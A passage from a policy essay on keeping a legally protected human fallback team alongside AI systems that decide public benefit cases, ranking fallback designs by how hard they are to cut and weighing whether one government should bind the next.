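Governments may be laxer with themselves because a fine on a ministry only moves money from one part of the state to another, whereas a bank that is fined loses the money. In the strictest rules described here, one body binds another: the EU binds banks, the NRC binds power companies, and the US federal government binds the states that run food stamps. A national government that wanted a durable fallback would probably have to give real power to a body it doesn't manage day to day, such as an audit office or a court.

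### Which designs would be hardest to cut?

The ranking below is based on how visible a cut would be and how much it would hurt the people making it. Each design is ranked as if it were used alone.

| Rank | Design | Would anyone notice a cut? | Cost to those making the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tested fallback as a condition of using AI | Yes, because an outside body would have to object or grant an exemption | They could lose the AI or the savings from it |
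| 2 | Right to a human decision | Yes, each claimant who is refused one | Court cases |
| 3 | Legal minimum with published drills | Yes, when the results come out | Embarrassment, but little money |
| 4 | Levy on AI contracts | Repeal would be public, but diverting the money might not be | Little, since agencies and suppliers would gain |
| 5 | Random share of cases | Mostly people inside the agency | Less knowledge of the AI's errors |
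| 6 | Authority that lapses | Hardly anyone, because routine renewal looks normal | Almost nothing |

No government seems to have tried any of these for AI on a large scale, so the order is a judgement based on loosely similar cases. The top and bottom places are more certain than the middle ones.

A design can be hard to cut and still preserve very little human capacity. The right to a human decision ranks second for durability, but it might keep only five caseworkers. The random share is the only design in which people decide ordinary cases every day even if nobody asks for a human, but it ranks fifth.

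The best arrangement would probably combine several of these measures. An agency could use AI to decide cases only if people decided 3 percent of them without seeing the AI's answer and its staff passed a surprise drill each year. A charge on each case would pay the auditor. If the agency failed the drill, the finance ministry would have to return part of the saving until the agency passed. Anyone who wanted to cut the 50 officers would then have to change the law or explain a failed drill, and the ministry would lose money until the law changed.

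The agency could also follow Patashnik's advice by giving more people a stake in the team. If it promoted mainly officials who had spent a year on the team deciding cases without AI, ambitious staff would want to join, and in time most senior managers would have served on it.

### Should one government bind the next?

Kasdin warned that locking money away in this way "isn't always a good approach", because annual funding lets a government end a programme that isn't working and respond to new needs. Only about 30 percent of US federal spending goes through the annual process, by his figures. If every agency protected the funding for its own safeguard, later governments would have even less spending to decide on.

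A law might also protect a bad fallback. In the earlier break-even example, a fallback that cost €20 million a year came to prevent only €4 million of losses a year. Protecting it for ten years would waste €160 million. The people who write the law can't know what AI will be like by the end of that period, and they might require an agency to keep paper forms that no claimant has used for years.

Voters who elect a government to cut administration and spend more on hospitals could also fairly object on democratic grounds if an earlier government had protected part of the administration from cuts.

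The best reply is that cutting the fallback constrains the next government more than keeping it does. A government that inherits 50 officers can abolish their posts in one budget, but one that inherits none can't get 1,667 officers even in a year. It would have to keep using the AI whatever its voters wanted.

The law would not fully protect the money, because a later legislature could repeal it by an ordinary vote. But the legislature would have to do so openly, with the latest drill results in front of it, whereas a ministry can trim an unprotected team without announcing it.

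This reply justifies protecting only a small team. At €4 a case, the 50 officers are a cheap way to keep a choice open. Protecting enough staff for 20 percent coverage would cost nearly seven times as much, and Kasdin's objection is much stronger against a team of that size. A government could reasonably protect 3 percent coverage by law and leave anything larger to the annual budget, where it would compete with other spending.

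The law could also require a full review after ten years, since Patashnik suggests that programmes without a strong constituency need at least a decade to take hold. A fixed date would give the finance ministry a set time to argue for cuts, but by then the legislature would have ten years of drill results and about 300,000 cases for comparing the officers with the AI.
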